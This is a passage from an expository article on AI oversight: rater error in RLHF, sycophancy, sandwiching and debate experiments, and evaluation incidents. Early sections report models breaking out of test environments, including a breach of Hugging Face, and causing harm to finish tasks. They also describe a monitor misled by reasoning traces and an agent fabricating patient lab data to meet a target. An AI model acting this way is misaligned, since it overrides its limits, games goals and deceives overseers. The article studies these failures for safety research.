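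In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgment and attributed the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. One of its monitors also relied too heavily on what the model said. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning trace, but only about 1% when it could, because the trace's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong.

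Anthropic also traced part of the misalignment to a decision by its own staff. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practiced on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible tasks on which it earned reward only by accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o that its trial users preferred.

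The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of those tasks. The copy's biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, though it suspects that rewards for exploiting faulty training tasks also contributed. Even if the incidents are called an alignment failure, the people involved are still partly responsible, because some of the model's faults came from how they had trained it.

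Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of itself. The replays can't fully reproduce the original conditions, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### What evaluators should tell a model

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for organizations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. Limits should be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access." An instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake, whereas a claim would then be false and wouldn't forbid the model from using it. Evaluators should also check before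 each evaluation that the environment is sealed, monitor runs as they happen, and confirm that every task has a solution.

Tasks that may have had no solution contributed to OpenAI's incident in July 2026, when its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI staff had seen models using the board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on June 27.

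Better instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may be too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The two newer models caused such harm only after saying that the environment was fake, which was true this time.

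### Vague goals and dishonest requests

Experiments can compare several ways of instructing a machine on the same task, which is rarely possible with incidents. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Participants earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

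| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out. The dial probably exaggerates how many people wanted the machine to lie, since every setting except full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls directly.

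In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, as did GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

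A human assistant can therefore act as a check on a bad instruction, but these models, all from 2024 or earlier, mostly didn't. Adding warnings usually reduced the cheating without eliminating it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on the specific behavior, placed in the user's message. This fits the replays of Opus 4.7, in which an explicit prohibition worked better than any hint. But such bans are hard to apply widely, because someone has to foresee each way of cheating.

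### Agents under performance targets

Instructions can also lead to dishonesty when nobody wants it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs in which they could reach a performance target more easily by breaking a rule. In one job, the agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, and its system prompt told it to include only people who met the medical criteria. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file met them. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were data entry errors and replaced them with made-up values that met the criteria.

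Each job came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to achieve the result and one that only described how much depended on it. Four language models graded each run, which counted as misaligned if their median score indicated an intentional violation. Misalignment rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

The wording made only a small difference on average. Across the 12 models, the violation rate was about 33% with the direct order and 29% with the softer version. The largest difference was in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, whose rate rose from 27.5% to 45% with the direct order. GPT-5.5 broke the rules slightly less often when ordered to succeed (17.5% against 25%), but the difference was only three runs out of 40. Softening a demand may therefore do little if the target remains. Both versions included the target, so the test can't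 show how many violations the target caused.

Many of the models later judged their own conduct in these runs unethical, much as Opus 4.7 had conceded that it lacked permission to attack a real company. Yet Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs on this test, possibly because Li and colleagues' system prompts stated the ethical and legal limits of each job, while Anthropic's prompts had set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic had also assigned Opus 4.7 to break into a computer system, and the model took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag before it turned to the real company, whereas Li and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps.

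## Why feedback alone cannot separate a rater's mistake from a preference

Sharma and colleagues already knew which answers were false when they counted how often raters chose falsehoods. A developer who has only the raters' choices cannot tell a mistake from a preference, because those choices depend on both what the raters want and how well they choose, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choices.

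Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out people's goals from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's behavior π is then

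π = p(R)

An observer sees a person's behavior, π, and wants to infer their reward function, R. For any π and R, there is a planner that connects them, namely one that ignores R and always produces π. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Observing more behavior doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

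### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- **A perfect chooser who wants exactly what they chose.** R is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The planner picks the action with the highest score.
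- **A perfectly perverse chooser who wants the opposite.** R is −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for every other action. The planner picks the action with the lowest score.

Both explanations reproduce the person's behavior exactly. A program for either one needs a description of that behavior and a few extra lines. No other explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function must also produce the behavior.

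A realistic explanation would probably be longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both halves of the realistic explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

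### Three explanations for one choice

Suppose a user credits Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and a rater prefers the answer that repeats the error. The rater may value agreement for its own sake, may believe that Plath wrote the poem, or may know that Donne wrote it but be too tired to read closely and pick the answer that matches the user's message. The dataset contains the same entry in all three cases.

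Some invented numbers show how well the three can match. Let g be the value the rater places on agreement, let q be the probability the rater gives to the user's claim, and let accuracy be worth 2 points. The agreeing answer's expected lead over the correction is

g + 2q − 2(1 − q)

A rater who values agreement at g = 2.4 and knows the claim is false (q = 0) gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.4. So does a rater who places no value on agreement but thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. A tired rater who knows the truth and places no value on agreement would also reach 60% if they skimmed 55% of the comparisons and picked the agreeing answer in each of those.

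The table shows how often each rater would choose the agreeing answer, at first and after two possible changes.

| Explanation | Recorded choices | After learning who wrote the poem | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values agreement | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Believes the false claim | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| Is tired | 60% | 60% | 12% |

A reward model trained on the recorded choices would learn the same 0.4-point preference for agreement from any of these raters. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask each rater again, once after telling them who wrote the poem and once after a rest. Existing datasets rarely allow even a rough version of this test. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually don't record workload, breaks or what the rater had just been reading.

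The proof applies even to the complete table. The second row exactly fits a perfect chooser who wants agreement before learning the author's name and correction afterwards. That explanation seems silly because people normally assume that learning a fact changes what someone believes, not what they want. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the rater's choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand and stays in, even though Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but interpreting that behavior already takes many assumptions about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative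 assumptions. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### What consistency checks can find

A rater may also have no real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They recommend repeating some items in later sessions and rewording others. In their analysis of rating data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

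Such checks miss mistakes that a rater makes every time. If the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always applies the wrong meaning can look perfectly reliable. So can a rater who is certain that Plath wrote "Song."

### Predicting people is not enough

Paul Christiano described much of this difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract from this any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considered that problem wide open.

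Christiano's main point is that a perfect predictor of human behavior is not necessarily a good model of a person, though researchers usually prefer the model that predicts better. Such a predictor also predicts people's mistakes, so a system that follows it will only imitate them. To do better than people, the system needs a model of their errors to identify which parts of their behavior to discard. Christiano thought simple error models could work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The same reasoning applies to reward models, which developers often judge by how well they predict raters' choices.

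Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data. They simulated people moving around a grid toward rewards, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or overcautious, and trained a neural network to infer how these people planned and what they were after. To get around the impossibility proof, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans almost perfectly or that the researchers already know the person's goals in some tasks.

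The table shows how much of the available reward a system would earn if it pursued the inferred goals.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that people make random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the errors, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the errors, with goals known in 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
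| Learn the errors with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was good at predicting behavior. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from near-perfect planning. A developer who judged the two by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about the person's goals.

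Learning the errors also had a drawback, because the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning model that assumed this recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network with known goals recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors, at least with the networks of the time. They did not test the method on real people.

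### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small flaw does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the harm depends on the flaw. In the worst case, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behavior and still lead to a badly wrong conclusion about the person's goal. But to construct this case, they had to place the person's errors on exactly the actions that appeared in the data.

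Their more hopeful result puts a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/c) · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior and the behavior the model expects from someone with the same goal. The constant c measures how quickly the observed behavior becomes less likely as the assumed goal moves away from the best-fitting one. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the average squared error to 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the limit. The result requires, roughly, that neither the real person nor the modeled one switches from chocolate to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to them. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

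They tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers made their model of the players more realistic.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single goal if the model of the person were correct. They also knew where the pad was. A developer who has only raters' choices can't calculate D, because D depends on how raters behave given their true goal, and that goal is what the developer is trying to find out.

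A known bias can even help reveal what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whatever rewards lie nearby. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, showing which one they value more. But an observer who didn't know about the optimism could not infer this preference from the behavior.

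### Using what raters believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to raters who misunderstand what they are judging. If a developer knows what a rater thought an answer contained, the developer can treat the rating as a judgment of that content instead of the answer's actual content. The theory assumes that raters add up the value of each feature they believe is present, and that the developer knows which features each answer has, which ones the rater believes it has, and the rater's exact score.

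One of their examples concerns computer code that may contain a security flaw. Suppose the rater values working code at 2 points and a security flaw at −5 (both numbers are invented). The rater sees a working program, misses its flaw and gives it 2 points. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the scores are compatible with any value for security flaws, including a positive one. A system trained on the resulting reward could learn to add flaws.

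If the rater also scores a second program and notices its flaw, that program gets −3. From the difference between the two scores, the developer can infer that a flaw lowers a score by 5 points, and can correct the first program's score to −3 as well, even though the rater still thinks it is safe. In general, the method works if the features that raters believe they see vary enough to determine the value of every feature that matters, so raters can often miss a problem as long as they sometimes notice it.

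The hard part is knowing what raters believe. Lang and Forré propose using an AI model's internal activity to represent both the real features and the features raters believe are there. To represent the beliefs, a developer could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They have not tested this, and they acknowledge that a model told to imitate a person may imitate the person's answers without sharing their blind spots internally. The developer would therefore still be relying on an assumption, about the model instead of the raters.

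### What a check needs

Checking for raters' mistakes therefore requires either a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on the raters or a defended assumption about how people err. A library catalog, for example, can show who wrote "Song." In the experiments, the known goals and the position of the landing pad served as the independent source.

Ordinary RLHF already assumes, through the Bradley–Terry formula, that raters' departures from their preferences are random. Developers seldom defend this assumption. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most major RLHF papers don't even give the rate at which their raters agreed. A better-supported approach would be to measure raters' errors on questions with known answers and assume that they make similar errors on similar questions. It is uncertain how widely this second assumption holds. Shah and colleagues,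 who made much the same assumption, warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

Two rested, well-informed raters may still disagree on a contested question of value, such as whether a post asking why there is no white history month is racist, and there is no reference to check the answer against. A theory of human error may not settle the matter either, because people also disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

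A majority vote, which *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes as "counting heads," is not evidence that the minority made a mistake.

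## Testing the people who judge

When developers have an independent source of correct answers, they can test raters against it. Otherwise, they can only compare a rater's judgments with that rater's earlier judgments or with other people's.

### Known answers and planted errors

One common check mixes questions with known answers into raters' ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial with 90 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each rater made nine comparisons, two of which had known answers, and earned a bonus for getting both right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven, on average. But those seven came from an existing preference dataset, so "accurate" presumably meant choosing what earlier raters had chosen. A rater who shared the earlier raters' preference for responses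 that agree with the user would have scored well.

Easy items mainly catch people who aren't reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and the researchers included some identical pairs as a check. Raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 cases, but on the real pairs their agreement about overall similarity was only 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found inconsistent ratings from people who had passed attention checks.

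To test raters for sycophancy, a developer would need items in which the user confidently states something false, like the misconceptions Sharma and colleagues used. It would also need items in which the user is right, because otherwise a rater could get a perfect score by always choosing the answer that contradicts the user.

Planted errors test whether reviewers can find faults in a longer piece of work. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of the 20 bugs an engineer planted in a program, along with 40 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewer found 80% of them, so there were about 50 and the reviewer missed about 10. If real bugs are only half as easy to spot, there were about 100 and the reviewer missed about 60. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study almost always marked down planted answers that had been written for a different prompt, but they missed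 many ordinary factual errors, so their success with the planted answers would have been a poor guide to how well they checked facts.

### Asking the same rater again

Repeating a question shows whether a rater has a stable view. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons between answers after three days. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they chose the same answer in only 17 of 29. The researchers then tested reward models only on the strong preferences.

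Some reversals are much larger. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Another rater gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests that meant nearly the same thing. Both asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. This helps explain why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed some of the majority's verdicts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because the consistent raters may have been too strict.

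The similarity raters had the opposite pattern. They were attentive, and when they saw a pair again, their new rating was always within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. They still disagreed with one another, so they were probably applying different standards, which more attention checks wouldn't fix.

A rater may also change their mind for a good reason. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) built a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers. They noticed that people need criteria to grade answers, but that grading also helps people work out their criteria. They call this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers people had seen.

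Suppose a rater starts by rewarding thorough answers, then finds an invented reference in the thirtieth answer and begins checking references. The rater's standards have improved, but the first 29 ratings still reflect the old ones. In a repeat test, this change would look like unreliability. The developer would do better to ask the rater why the ratings changed, update the instructions and have the rater grade the early answers again. Because of criteria drift, an answer key written before anyone has seen the model's answers may also leave out important faults.

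### Why agreement is weak evidence

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 comparisons and cites rates of 60% to 75% for comparison. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because two people choosing between two answers by coin flip would agree half the time.

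Suppose each rater independently picks the right answer with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 73% if q is about 84%. But it is also 73% if q is about 16%, so the same figure fits raters who are usually right and raters who are usually wrong.

Agreement between raters can rise as their bias gets worse. If 60% of raters would choose the sycophantic answer to a prompt, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time. If 90% would choose it because they share a misconception, two raters agree 82% of the time. A developer that discards comparisons with low agreement would throw out the first prompt and keep the second.

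Majority voting has a similar problem. If each of five independent raters picks the sycophantic answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. The table shows the results with more raters, and when only 40% of raters favor the sycophantic answer.

| Number of raters | Sycophantic answer wins if 60% favor it | Sycophantic answer wins if 40% favor it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
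| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting works well when most raters are right and their mistakes are independent, but it strengthens the error when most are wrong. It also hides disagreement. The dataset records only the winning answer, so nobody sees that, for example, two of five raters objected.

This can make a large difference in training. In the earlier example, a 60% preference for agreement raised a model's rate of agreeing with a false belief from 30% to 76% under strong optimization pressure. If the developer trained on the majority votes of five raters instead, the preference in the reward model's training data would rise to 68%, and the same pressure would raise the rate to 95%. Training on all five individual votes would at least keep the preference at 60%.

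Having raters discuss their reasons is more informative than counting votes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), people labeled whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. They then reviewed their own labels and one another's. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after people withdrew labels they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after peers rejected other labels. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing disputed labels leaves less to disagree about. But the review exposed errors that had looked like ordinary differences of opinion, though it would miss a misconception that all the reviewers shared.

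### Comparing non-experts with experts

Experts can catch shared mistakes, but developers want to know how well people can oversee a model when no expert is available. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practice this. Researchers choose a task on which a model could do better than ordinary people but worse than experts, such as giving health advice. Non-experts try to get good advice from the model without help from doctors, who judge the result only at the end. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

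*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment, a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an Anthropic model that often made mistakes. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from practice exams in specialized subjects. The other, QuALITY, covered stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

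| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed the best person in each group for doing too well on their own. People also became too confident. When the group was 99% confident, the most the scoring allowed, it was right on 81% of the MMLU questions.

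It is unclear how much the participants oversaw the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and found that people did best on MMLU when they didn't consult the model, and worse the longer they talked to it. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

A rough calculation supports this. If people know some answers and guess among four options on the rest, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43%. With basic prompting, the model also scored 57.2%. Someone who answered the 43% they knew and copied the model on the other 57% would score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 76%, almost exactly the participants' score. This assumes the model does equally well on the questions people don't know. Such a person would never catch the model's mistakes on those questions, where oversight matters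 most. The explanation fits QuALITY less well, because participants had no time to read the stories and often asked the model for quotations they could check.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions correctly, while the model alone got 75%. In the second, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers about law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) and could research them online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but these did not give them an overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

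The best recent result is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one side, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted votes by groups of judges were the most accurate, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

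The starting figures are below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. So the debates helped people correct their mistakes, but participants who judged alone still chose the false statement 42% of the time. A test of whether the improvement carried over to related questions was inconclusive.

### People who review an algorithm's advice

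Many organizations already rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this safeguard at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. According to the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

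A reviewer can reject much of an AI's advice without correcting its bias. If 20% of the AI's recommendations are discriminatory, and the reviewer accepts 55% of those and 55% of the others, then 20% of the accepted recommendations are still discriminatory. The reviewer's own decisions in the cases where they rejected the recommendation may be no fairer.

A University of Washington experiment found that reviewers can also adopt an algorithm's bias. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signaled their race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

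Reviewers do better when they can check the advice against evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements. An AI recommended an answer on each requirement and cited the relevant documents, which reduced the searching and let the students verify its answers. On requirements that took a lot of searching, the students made up to 62% fewer errors with the AI than without it. Reviewers of hiring recommendations rarely have a document that settles whether a recommendation is fair, so they can't check the advice in the same way.

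These findings matter for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. It also calls for overseers to be able to override a system and to recognize their own tendency to rely on it too much. *Better together*, a legal analysis, lists correcting AI bias among the purposes of human oversight. But EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded from the Centre's study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

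A company could therefore put a qualified person in charge of every decision and still prevent little discrimination. To check whether the oversight works, it could occasionally give reviewers recommendations it knows are biased and measure whether they reject those more often than sound ones. Overriding the AI more often isn't enough, since overriding good advice is also a mistake. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that human judges tend to give too much weight to the most noticeable features of a case.

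### Telling raters to watch for sycophancy

Developers could tell raters not to reward flattery and show them examples. This might well work for blatant flattery, which most people can recognize. But nobody seems to have published a test comparing models trained on ratings from people who did and did not receive that instruction.

The evidence is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found very different preferences for agreement in three datasets, and they think the task given to raters is part of the reason. Voters on Chatbot Arena may choose what they personally like, while raters for Community Alignment, a project about differences in values, may have judged the answers more critically. As the stakes of a conversation rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. The datasets also differ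 in other ways, though, so the raters' task may not explain these differences.

People can apply a written definition of sycophancy fairly consistently. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people, two of whom had helped write the paper, used written guidelines to classify 48 interactions. Pairs of them agreed 86.1% of the time. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the five researchers labeled whether replies suggested that the user had done something wrong, and they agreed 75.2% of the time.

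*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tried an instruction of this kind on AI models playing judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. Telling the models that they had a duty to correct errors raised the share of rulings that corrected the error from 9% to 25%. The models rarely adopted the error, and the instruction didn't change how often they did. An instruction may similarly make human raters more willing to penalize errors they notice without helping them notice more, though results from AI models may not apply to people.

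Whether an instruction would help depends on why the rater chose the sycophantic answer.

| Reason for the choice | Likely effect of an instruction |
|---|---|
| Knows the user is wrong but thinks agreeing is kinder | Could fix the error by putting accuracy first |
| Believes the same false claim | Little, unless the rater also gets the facts |
| Cannot see a fault in the model's work | Little, unless the rater sees more of the work |
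| Is tired or rushed | Little, unless working conditions improve |
| Has a different idea of what counts as flattery | Replaces the rater's definition with the developer's, which may be worse |

An instruction can also make raters overcorrect, as probably happened when OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to reward humility. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 prompts and wrong in 20. Without an instruction, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 95% of the time when the user is right and 60% when the user is wrong, which makes 4 + 12 = 16 mistakes. If a warning about sycophancy lowers those rates to 80% and 30%, the sycophantic mistakes fall from 12 to 6, but the total rises to 16 + 6 = 22.

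Instructing the people who compare answers would also not affect what a model learns before that stage. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets on an internal measure of sycophancy. In all three model families they studied, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, not comparisons. The people who write or select those examples would need instructions too.

A single experiment could test both a warning about sycophancy and Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Researchers would first quiz participants on a range of facts, then have them write prompts that mention what they believe. For their own prompts and other people's, participants would compare an answer that agrees with the stated belief and one that corrects it, matched for length and tone. Half the participants would get the warning.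 Some prompts would contain true beliefs, to show whether the warning makes raters reject agreement even when the belief is correct.

The quiz would help separate the possible causes. If strangers who share a misconception favor agreement as much as the prompt's author does, the shared belief is probably responsible, and independent raters would help only when they don't share it. If prompt authors favor agreement more than strangers with the same belief, people probably dislike being corrected themselves. If strangers who know the claim is false still favor agreement, they may be choosing what seems kind, and the warning should affect them most. Researchers would need roughly 390 independent ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

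## Auditing the data, the reward model and the trained model

An auditor can search for signs of a mistake in the raters' comparisons, the reward models trained on them and the chat models trained with those reward models. Developers still have this material even if the raters finished their work years ago and can't take part in new experiments.

### What the raters' choices have in common

Sharma and colleagues found the preference for agreement in hh-rlhf by testing a list of 23 features, a method that can only expose biases someone has thought to list. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model read comparisons along with the raters' choices and suggest rules that would explain them, such as choosing the more polite answer. A program grouped similar rules and kept one from each group. The language model then applied each remaining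 rule to the comparisons, and the program kept the rules that most often picked the same answer as the rater. To test these rules, a language model used them to predict the raters' choices on new comparisons.

Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in the AlpacaEval dataset to test whether the method could recover preferences that differ from the language model's own. GPT-4o derived rules from 65 of the reversed comparisons. With these rules, it correctly predicted 66% of the reversed choices in new comparisons, up from 27% without them. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules, so an audit's result can depend on which model runs it.

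The researchers then tested suspicious-looking rules on about 13,000 real comparisons. A rule to choose the overly long answer matched the raters' choices in 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons where it applied, and in 57.7% of those in PRISM, a dataset from a diverse group of 1,396 raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates mean the overly long answer scores about 0.3 points higher. PRISM's raters often favored neutral answers, while Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject them.

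A rule can match raters' choices even if they didn't follow it. Probably nobody set out to reward padding, and several lists of rules may fit the same choices equally well. Findeis and colleagues still consider such a match worrying, because a model can learn the pattern whatever the raters' reasons were.

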